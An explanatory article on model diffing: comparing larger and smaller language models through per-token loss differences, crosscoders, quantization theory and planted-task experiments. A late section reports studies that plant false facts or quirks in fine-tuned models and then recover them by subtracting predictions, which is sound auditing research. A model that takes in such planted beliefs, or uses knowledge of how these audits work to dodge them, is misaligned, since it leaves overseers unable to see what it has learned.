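# Finding what a larger language model newly learns by comparing it with a smaller one

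## What is subtracted, and what counts as newly learned

A language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, or parameters, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that did come next. They usually build models of several sizes, measured by the number of weights. The larger models predict better on average, and some can do things that the smaller ones cannot. Developers don't choose most of these abilities in advance, and a benchmark can only detect an ability that somebody thought to test.

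Another way to find what a larger model has newly learned is to compare it with a smaller one. The best model to compare it with is one of another size from the same family, trained on the same data, or a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights saved earlier in training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released Pythia, the standard research family, for this kind of work (*Pythia*, 2023). It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. Researchers can run two such models on the same text and subtract their predictions, or compare the internal computations that lead to those predictions. They call the search for such differences, usually the internal ones, model diffing.

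### Per-token loss and the per-token difference

If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss at that token is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0 nats when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. (Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report the loss in bits; a nat is about 1.44 bits.) Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text, so a lower perplexity, like a lower loss, means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 has the same average loss as one that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/10.

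The quantity to subtract is the log-probability of the actual next token:

per-token difference = ln p(larger model) − ln p(smaller model)

A positive difference means the larger model predicted better, and a negative difference means it predicted worse. With two checkpoints, the later one takes the place of the larger model. The difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8.

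Comparing two models token by token shows differences that are lost in an average over the text. Suppose the models predict 99 tokens of a 100-token text equally well, but the probability of the last token rises from 0.01 in the smaller model to 0.64 in the larger. That token's log-probability rises by ln 64, or 4.16 nats, so the average gain is 0.042 nats per token and perplexity falls by about 4%. The average gain is about the same for a second pair of models in which every token improves a little, say from 0.50 to 0.52. In the first pair, the larger model may have learned to do a multiplication, while in the second it has become slightly better at predicting every token. A loss on one token can also cancel a gain on another, leaving the average unchanged.

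Real models show the first pattern too. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models that differ in the scale of their starting weights, and finds that the overall fall in loss came from large gains on a minority of tokens. Tokens also contribute unequally to the average. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common but added very little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had assigned a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. Frequent strings can also dominate perplexity and hide subtler differences on rarer ones, as *Paloma* (2023) points out.

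*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares Llama 2 models on about 80 million words of mixed text. The 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 8.77 per word and the 7-billion-parameter model 9.86, an average difference of 0.12 nats per word. The chat version of the 7-billion model did far worse, at 13.91. Yet when Tjuatja and Neubig searched for groups of similar words in similar contexts on which the chat version and the original 7-billion model clearly differed, the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 groups they found.

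### Conditions for a fair subtraction

Both models must read the same text, with the same preceding context at each token. They should also share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model reads "lighthouse" as a single token and the other reads it as "light" and "house", there is no common token to compare. Sibling models normally share a tokenizer. For other pairs, researchers can multiply token probabilities to get the probability of a whole word. If a model gives "light" a probability of 0.2 and then "house" 0.9, the probability of "lighthouse" is 0.18.

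Pimentel and Meister (2024) show in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that this product needs a correction for many models. The tokenizers of the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of the token "light" includes the chance that "house" follows. To get the probability of the complete word, one multiplies the product by the chance that a new word starts right after "light" and divides by the chance that a new word starts where "light" does. When Pimentel and Meister reran two earlier studies of human language with the correction, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held.

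Bits per byte is a cruder remedy. It divides the total loss on a text by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it as "tokenization-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) disagree in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, and I think their argument is decisive. Bits per byte equals tokens per byte times bits per token. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of log₂ V bits per token. A bigger vocabulary raises the bits per token and lowers the tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, such a model's bits per byte is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two untrained models whose 200,000-token vocabularies were built by different methods differed by 0.88 bits per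 byte, although neither had learned anything. Bits per byte is also an average, so it cannot show where in a text a gain lies.

The two models should also have learned from the same data. Otherwise the difference between them may only show that one was trained on more computer code. The Pythia and OLMo 2 families meet this condition, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Many other released families do not meet the condition. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models made by cutting weights out of a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1, and then training what remained to imitate the larger model's predictions (distillation). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones at a later stage of training. Subtracting such a model from its teacher partly measures how well it copied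 the teacher. Even the Pythia models differ in more than size, since the learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest, and two training runs of the same size differ somewhat by chance.

Finally, neither model should have trained on the text. A larger model can memorize more of its training text word for word, so a large positive difference on text it trained on may be recall. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable source, the held-out validation set of OLMo 3, which contains 18,523 documents, including books, code, Wikipedia and Reddit. Comparing checkpoints requires particular care because the later one may have trained on the passage after the earlier one was saved. Researchers can check this for Pythia, since the exact training data behind every checkpoint is public.

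### Features and sparse autoencoders

Comparing two models internally starts with their activations, the long lists of numbers, or vectors, that a model computes at each layer as it processes a token. Single numbers in these vectors are often hard to interpret, but certain directions in the vector space tend to correspond to a recognisable concept or pattern, such as a refusal or a line of HTML. Researchers call these directions features and treat an activation vector as roughly a sum of the few features that apply at that token.

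A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such features. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths, f = ReLU(Ex + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Df + c, and each column of the matrix D is one feature. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ under a rule that keeps most strengths at zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, sets out the standard rule, which adds a penalty proportional to each strength times the length of its column in D. Another rule, BatchTopK, keeps the N × k largest strengths in a batch of N inputs and sets the rest to zero.

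### Three meanings of "newly learned"

"Newly learned" can mean that the larger model predicts some tokens better than the smaller one, succeeds at a task the smaller one fails, or has an internal feature the smaller one lacks. None of these guarantees the others, though people easily treat them as interchangeable.

A model can get better at predicting the right answer and still fail the task. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) consider a model that gives the right answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options, but fails if it puts the rest on one of them. So a smaller model could give the right answer 0.3, spread the rest evenly, and pass, while a larger model could give the right answer 0.4 and one wrong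 answer 0.6, and fail, despite a per-token difference of +0.29 nats. In their tests on the science benchmark ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer rose closely with training compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share dropped to 40% when they measured the probability relative to the other options. A larger model can also predict better without having learned a new feature, by becoming surer of a guess that the smaller model already made.

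A model can improve at a task without gaining new internal machinery. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The original model wrote the text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the trained model's activations to choose one of 5 to 15 reasoning behaviours, such as checking a result, and added a vector to the original model's activations to induce it. For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, this recovered about 76% of the gain from training on three sets of mathematics problems. For models trained by distillation, it recovered only 11%, so new machinery probably matters more there. Even the 76% depended on something learned in training, because the trained model was still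 used to determine when to steer.

A model can succeed at a task without predicting the reference answer better. As Schaeffer and Koyejo note, many different programs pass the same tests. A model can therefore write a correct program while giving a lower probability to the reference program.

An internal feature may never affect the output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a linear classifier, which finds one direction in the activations, to separate right answers from wrong ones. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. They studied each model separately, but a larger model could acquire this kind of knowledge without passing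 any new test.

The opposite error is to read too much into a feature. When researchers say the smaller model "lacks" a feature, they usually mean that a dictionary contains a model-exclusive feature, which helps reconstruct the larger model's activations but not the smaller model's. They look for these features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether such features reflect real differences in computation or more superficial differences in representation. Dictionaries also vary with their random starting point. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which only about 30% of features matched between large autoencoders trained on the same data, though 93% matched between their own autoencoders, which had only 15 features.

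Papers disagree about how closely average loss tracks task success. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found instead that models with equal loss scored alike on 12 tasks, regardless of their size or the number of tokens they were trained on. *Nexus* (2026) changed the training method and got two models of 1.2 billion parameters whose losses on ordinary text differed by 0.007, while their losses on the knowledge test MMLU differed by 0.086. For models that share a training recipe, the 2024 result is probably the better guide, so average loss should rank them fairly well on familiar tests. That result is less helpful for an unexpected capability, which by definition was not among the 12 tasks.

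## Theory and planted tasks: what extra size should add

Two theories predict that the skills a larger model has and a smaller one lacks are mostly those rarely needed for the training text. Researchers have tested this by planting their own tasks in the training data, so that they know what there was to learn and how often each model saw it, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

### Skills in order of use

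In their quantization model, Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, such as recalling one fact or continuing a numbered list, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills are needed far more often than others, and learning those lowers the average loss most. Models of every size should therefore learn skills in the same order, starting with the most common. A larger model then has all the skills of a smaller one, plus the next most common ones.

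Michaud and colleagues also assume that the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th skill on the list matters for a fraction of tokens

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on a single skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

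Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is close to the integral of pₖ from n to infinity, which gives

Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for n = N/C skills. The reducible loss (the part above a) then falls in proportion to N^−α. Many all-or-nothing gains can therefore add up to the smooth power law that developers see when they plot average loss against size.

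The same reasoning applies to data. If a model needs τ examples to learn a skill, D training examples teach it every skill down to the one for which D × pₙ = τ. The number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reuses this derivation for cases where training text is limited. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so the number of skills learned depends on both the parameters and the amount of unique data.

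Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across the first six Pythia models, though the seventh and largest did not fit the trend. Since 10^−0.083 is 0.83, a model with ten times the parameters has about 17% less reducible loss. This modest fall would come with a lot of learning, because in the theory the larger model has ten times as many skills. Suppose the smaller model has 1,000 skills and the larger has 10,000. By the formula, the 9,000 new skills together matter for about 9% of tokens. An average new skill matters for about one token in 100,000, and the rarest for about one in 270,000. If the two models' predictions were compared over a million tokens, the rarest skill would matter for about four of them.

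To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity, with 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it identifies the subtask. Each subtask has its own three task bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a network cannot partly solve a subtask by finding only some of its bits. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The researchers trained simple networks with 10 to 500 neurons, and in separate runs varied the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million.

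The average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. On any single subtask, though, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly once the network or the dataset passed a certain size. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order from most to least frequent.

Some details did not fit the theory. The results were noisier when network size varied than when the amount of data did, possibly because a network's starting weights influence which subtasks it learns. If so, part of the difference between two models is due to chance. The time to learn a subtask also grew more slowly than 1/p, so the loss fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, though it predicts the one for parameters well. The paper proposes a "Domino"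 model instead, in which finishing one skill sets off the learning of the next.

It is much less certain whether ordinary text breaks up into skills like this. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and computed the gradient for each, which is the change to the weights that would most affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, because tokens that rely on the same skill should involve the same weights. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same method gave 1.1 on the sparse parity data, where the true exponent was 1.4.

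Predictions of most tokens also improve at several model sizes rather than one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if several skills contribute to predicting each token, but they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that the theory treats skills as independent, when some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which checkpoints of language models mastered component tasks before the tasks that combine them. So a larger model's new skills may include fairly common ones that depend on rare ones.

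### Undertrained or too small

A smaller model may lack a skill because it has not yet seen enough text, or because a model of its size would never learn the skill from that mixture of text. The distinction matters when comparing two models, because a smaller model that is only undertrained could learn the same skill if it were trained for longer.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, turn this into a pair of definitions. They start from the usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

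L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited data the last term vanishes, so a smaller model's loss cannot fall below a floor of L₀ + A/N^α. They compare this floor with the loss the larger model reached on a limited budget. If the floor is lower, the larger model's advantage is "learnable via data scaling", and the smaller model is only undertrained. If the floor is higher, part of the advantage is "learnable via model scaling", and no amount of the same data will recover it. Suppose the smaller model finishes training with a loss of 2.9 and the larger with 2.7. If the smaller model's floor is 2.6, it can catch up completely. If its floor is 2.8, more data would recover half of the gap, but closing the other half would require a larger model.

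Huang and colleagues argue that power laws already imply gaps of the second type. They compare an exponent of 0.46 for unlimited data with one of 0.34 for compute-optimal training, in which developers choose the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. This step does not follow from the formula, which gives the same exponent in both cases, but the conclusion still holds. At the compute-optimal point, the data term equals α/β times the size term, so the larger model's reducible loss is (1 + α/β) × A/N^α. The smaller model's floor is above that whenever the larger model is more than (1 + α/β)^(1/α) times its size. With Huang and colleagues' values of 0.46 for α and 0.51 for β, this threshold is about 4. With 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, it would be about 10.

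By this estimate, a smaller model could eventually match the average loss of a compute-optimal model twice its size. But it might do so by improving on different tokens, and still lack some of the larger model's skills. Huang and colleagues note that power laws may also not hold as data grows without limit. To find out which skills a smaller model cannot learn, they used tasks whose frequency and difficulty they could set.

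### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

Their simplest setting is a mixture of up to 32 regression tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task asks for certain combinations of them, which are its features. A feature's strength is the amount of the task's answer that depends on it. The network has to squeeze the input into a shorter list of N numbers, where N is its width, and answer from those. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as

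utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A common task might make up 92% of the examples and a rare one 8%, each with three features, with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9.

| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility | Smallest width that learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.92 × 1 | 0.920 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.92 × 1/4 | 0.230 | 2 |
| Common task, third | 0.92 × 1/9 | 0.102 | 3 |
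| Rare task, first | 0.08 × 1 | 0.080 | 4 |
| Rare task, second | 0.08 × 1/4 | 0.020 | 5 |
| Rare task, third | 0.08 × 1/9 | 0.009 | 6 |

A network of width 3 uses all its capacity on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network of width 4 also learns the rare task's first feature, which removes 73% of its error on that task. The two networks therefore differ only in what they have learned about the rare task.

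The narrower network has room for three features, and the rare task has three, so it would learn that task perfectly if it trained on nothing else. When it trains on both tasks, it uses that space for the common task because doing so reduces the training loss more. If the rare task's share rose above 10%, a network of width 3 would give up the common task's third feature for the rare task's first. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers who want a particular skill may do better to add examples of it than to build a larger model.

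In networks of many widths trained on 32 tasks, the losses matched the ranking. The order depended on strength as well as frequency, so the leading features of a rarer task could come before the weaker features of a more common one. Tasks that fell below the cutoff after 100,000 steps were no better after a million.

The ranking describes the best network of each width, and Huang and colleagues also explain how training reaches that network. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, most of which come from common tasks. They prove that the common tasks' pull on the weights is at most 2√(λδ), where λ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the amount of common-task signal the network has not yet captured. In a wide network, δ shrinks towards zero, so the pull fades and the remaining neurons can represent something else, whereas in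 a narrow network δ stays large and the common tasks keep pulling on every neuron.

Suppose a model has a single neuron that points almost exactly in the direction the common task needs, and an example of the rare task turns it slightly towards another direction. Each later example of the common task multiplies that turn by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.01, about 13% of the turn is left after 100 common examples. If the next rare example comes much later than that, almost none of the turn is left to build on. With two neurons, one can specialise in each task, and the model keeps what it learns about the rare task.

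Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more and built on it.

### Planted tasks in language models

They then used the OLMo family's training pipeline to train real language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they had inserted two artificial tasks. Both tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a secret number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by one of two answer words, which shows whether the first token's number is smaller. In "address analyze pony", for example,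 "pony" means true. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, ignoring hundreds. The models saw only half of each task's 10,000 examples in training, so they can pass the test only by working out the hidden order or arithmetic.

Task frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. For the comparison task, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means one example in each batch of about 4 million tokens. The lowest frequency means one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 in a full run.

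Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and did better on unseen examples. For modular addition, only the larger models with frequent examples did more than memorise the training half. In a model that had learned the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced the value along that direction with one from another example, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time. Larger models represented this order more clearly. In this experiment, better prediction, success at a new task and a new internal feature appeared together, but they need not in general.

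The best evidence on undertraining comes from plotting the loss on the comparison task against the loss on ordinary text. When the task's frequency was between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. Smaller models moved along it more slowly, as expected if they were only undertrained. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the lowest of those frequencies, the smaller models left the curve one by one, and their loss on the task levelled off while the larger models kept improving.

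A plateau within one training run does not prove a permanent limit. All five sizes started from the same learning rate, 0.0003. Pythia's developers trained their smallest model at more than three times that rate, so the small models here might have got somewhat further with better tuning.

Huang and colleagues looked for overwriting in these models too. They inserted one comparison example in every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches, keeping the total the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task. This fits the theory, but bunching the examples also means fewer training steps include the task, which could slow learning without any forgetting.

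The gradients are more direct evidence. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues computed the direction in which the weights should move to improve at it. They compared this with the direction in which each batch pushed the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million model. For the 20-million model it varied widely from batch to batch. With ordinary text alone, the similarity was 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion model, so the push was unrelated to the task. In the 20-million model it was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text kept moving the same weights along the direction that mattered for the task. Part of this difference is geometric, since two random directions overlap less when there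 are more weights, but that is also one reason to expect less interference in a larger model.

Something similar may happen in training on ordinary text, without planted tasks. *Language model scaling laws and zero-sum learning* describes an abrupt slowdown in progress during training and attributes it to conflict between tokens, where a change that lowers the loss on one token raises it on another. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it.

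Huang and colleagues do not claim that their account is complete. Larger models can also represent things that smaller ones cannot and learn more from each example, and these explanations may all hold at once. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another explanation, from a team at MIT, based on how models pack many concepts into limited space. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or ones trained far beyond the usual amount. In the language models, they varied only how often tasks appeared, because there is no good measure of a natural task's complexity. They also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo models learn from ordinary text, so the results might differ for much rarer tasks.

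If two runs differ only in how often a planted task appears, any difference in their results beyond chance must be caused by that frequency. But planting cannot show that natural skills behave the same way. The regression tasks share no features by design, and a three-token puzzle with secret numbers has little in common with the rest of the text. A natural skill such as long division overlaps with many others, and a model that already knows most of the parts might learn it from very few examples.

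### Facts that need a minimum size

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) planted facts instead of puzzles. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies into web text. They trained models with the Pythia design, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on 32 billion tokens. Models below a certain size remembered almost none of the biographies, but accuracy quickly rose past 60% above that size. The smaller the share of biographies in the mixture, the larger the model had to be to remember them. The jump also appeared in the loss, so scoring answers as simply right or wrong did not cause it.

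With biographies at 20% of the mixture, Gu and colleagues found that longer training barely helped a 70-million-parameter model. Its accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Removing biographies worked much better. A 410-million-parameter model that learned almost nothing from the full set reached 40% accuracy after they removed 44% of the people, because each remaining person then appeared more often. When they removed only 37.5%, its accuracy stayed near zero.

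Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity does best to use each unit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. In a small model, general knowledge of web text lowers the loss more than the biographies do. As the model grows, adding capacity for web text helps less, until the biographies become worth storing and the model stores most of them at once. They derive from this that the lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the size of the model and α is the exponent for its loss on web text. They predicted a value of 1.28 for α+1 and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times rarer.

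The quantization model leads to the same law by different reasoning. In this theory, a model with ten times the parameters reaches ten times further down a list of skills, and the frequency of the kth skill falls as k^−(α+1). The theories give different reasons why a small model doesn't learn the rare items, but they all predict that the difference between two sizes lies in a band of frequencies just below what the smaller model can learn.

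Released models provide some support for this. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on facts from Wikidata, estimating how common each fact is from visits to the matching Wikipedia page. The minimum popularity at which a model reliably knew a fact fell roughly as a power of model size, at a different rate in each family. They also saw sudden jumps when they planted exercises on calculating the slope of a line. They expect a less obvious jump for a mixed source such as Wikipedia, because its contents vary in difficulty and each piece may have its own threshold.

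### The order of training

Both sets of experiments mixed the planted material evenly or almost evenly through the training data, but developers often save code, mathematics and reasoning for the later stages. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) shows that this order can hold back small models even when they have enough data and capacity for the later task, because they commit much of their capacity too early. The paper trained small image classifiers first on pictures with random labels and then mostly on pictures with correct ones. Even after long further training, narrow networks ended up clearly worse than networks of the same size that had seen correct labels from the start, while wide networks ended up almost the same either way.

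Harwani and Zheng trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second half. Every model finished with a higher loss on English than one trained on English throughout. The evidence that this problem shrinks with size comes from the image classifiers. The language model runs do not show this, because the larger models also had more data to learn.

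As a remedy, Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of the training steps with batches of English that the model would otherwise have seen only later. In 1-billion-parameter models, this reduced the damage in every combination they tried and lowered the combined loss on the two kinds of text. So when a smaller model fails to learn something under one training recipe, it may still learn it under a better one, and a difference between sibling models shows only what extra size added under their shared recipe.

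### Looking for a planted skill blind

Planting a skill would also be a good way to test the comparison methods. A researcher could plant a task that only the larger model learns, give both models to someone who doesn't know the task, and see whether that person can find it by subtraction. Nobody appears to have published such a test with two sizes of model.

Models like those of Huang and colleagues would suit it, but the search would not be easy. At a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the comparison task appears about once in 4 million tokens. If the smaller model already knows that one of the two answer words comes next, and gives each a probability of 0.5, the larger model can gain at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, each time. Averaged over all the text, that is less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token. Modular addition would stand out more, because raising the probability of the correct answer from 1 in 100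 to nearly 1 gains 4.6 nats.

The closest published test compares models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of texts. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) took 20 fine-tuned models, each with planted false facts about one of five subjects, such as baking cakes or Roman concrete. They prompted each model with almost nothing, such as the word "The" or no text at all. At each step they picked the next token using the fine-tuned model's log-probability plus that value minus the original model's log-probability. One language model summarised 50 of the resulting texts, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5 against the planted facts. A score of 4 required at least two specific details, such as a name or a number.

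The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models, and the method needed no hint about the subject. An existing method that uses differences in activations averaged 2.42 and usually recovered only the general topic. The subtraction mattered most in the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters. When Brzozowski and colleagues left out the subtraction, the average grade was 1.82 for that model and 3.71 for a model with 1 billion parameters.

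The comparison also turned up a detail that nobody had planted on purpose or was looking for. The texts repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in some and the chair of a drug committee in others. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her, and for four of the five subjects she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents.

These are easy cases, though, because narrow fine-tuning teaches a model about one subject, and most of what changes points to that subject. A larger model from the same family is better at thousands of things, and a planted skill would have to stand out from all of them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) detected the purpose of fine-tuning in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, even from unrelated text. It warns that this makes the models unrealistic and recommends mixing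 in as much unrelated training data as possible. Results also depend on how the behavior was planted. In tests on small Gemma models with planted quirks, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that comparing the features of sparse autoencoders left little signal above the noise, while *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding relevant features in all ten of its models with a modified crosscoder.

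## Token-by-token comparisons of released models

Released models such as Llama 2 and Qwen3 have no deliberately planted tasks, so researchers who compare two of them have no known differences to check their findings against. They can only look for tokens that the larger model predicts better and try to work out why. The first large studies to do this, from 2022 and 2023, used the OPT and Pythia families. Those models are far weaker than current ones, but the studies are still the main evidence on how size changes predictions of individual tokens.

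### Different sizes at the same perplexity

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed six of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, through training. All six used the same tokenizer and trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The researchers used 18 to 36 checkpoints of each model to score 102,350 tokens from the openings of 50 books.

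For a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it. Xia and colleagues divided each token's perplexity at every later checkpoint i by its perplexity at a starting checkpoint j, and fitted a straight line to the results:

perplexity at i / perplexity at j = α + β(i − j)

A token counted as "downward" if the slope β was negative with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that the model was still learning to predict it. For example, a token whose probability rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 is downward, because the ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. If the slope was positive by the same test, the token was "upward", and the model was getting worse at predicting it. Tokens with no clear slope counted as "stagnated" if their perplexity at the start and at the end was within 5% of their average. About 60% of tokens fitted one of the three classes, and the rest fluctuated too much.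 The classes are rough because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, which makes the p-values overstate how certain a trend is.

The tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training had also stagnated in the larger models, but many tokens that the 175-billion-parameter model had finished learning by that stage were still improving in the smaller ones. The stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, articles, punctuation and the later parts of words. These tokens make up much of any text, and sibling models should differ little on them.

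The upward tokens, which the 1.3-billion-parameter model was getting worse at, are harder to explain. Larger models also got worse at them for a while but then improved. Xia and colleagues checked the tokens' parts of speech and positions and found nothing that set them apart. Chance probably plays some part, because tokens chosen for one model's bad results will tend to look better in any other model. But chance would not make the larger models get worse first. Whatever the cause, a positive per-token difference can arise because the smaller model has become worse at predicting that token.

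The most important result appeared when Xia and colleagues plotted the perplexity of each class of tokens against a model's perplexity on the whole validation set instead of against training compute. The curves for the different model sizes largely overlapped. A small model late in training and a large model early in training made similar predictions when they had the same overall perplexity. The exceptions were the upward tokens chosen with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and texts generated by subtracting one model's predictions from another's.

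Much of the difference between two model sizes may therefore be a difference in training progress. A larger model reaches any given perplexity after less text. If all sizes pass through the same stages, comparing a finished 1.3-billion-parameter model with a finished 13-billion-parameter one is much like comparing an earlier checkpoint with a later one, and many of the gains are things the smaller model would have learned next. Researchers could separate the two effects by also testing the larger model's checkpoint from when its perplexity equalled the smaller model's final value. Advantages already present at that checkpoint come from size or chance, while those that appear only afterwards came with general progress.

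General progress may still be beyond the smaller model, because its size limits how low its loss can go. The overlap also describes averages over thousands of common tokens. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, small models stopped improving on a planted task that appeared once in about 4 million tokens. A sample of 102,350 tokens has about a 1 in 40 chance of containing one example of such a task, so it is too small to show an exception of this kind.

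*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) supports the idea of shared stages. It measures how closely models' word probabilities follow simple statistics at each point in training, such as how common a word is, how often it follows the previous one to four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. The paper reports that the phases are consistent across models that differ in size, design and training data.

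### Better prediction without better answers

Xia and colleagues also looked for text on which larger models would do worse. They replaced 20% to 100% of the tokens in film subtitles with random ones, but perplexity still fell as models grew, even on entirely random text. They suggest that larger models are better at picking up the character of the preceding text and predicting more of the same. A larger model can therefore have a positive per-token difference on text that contains no knowledge.

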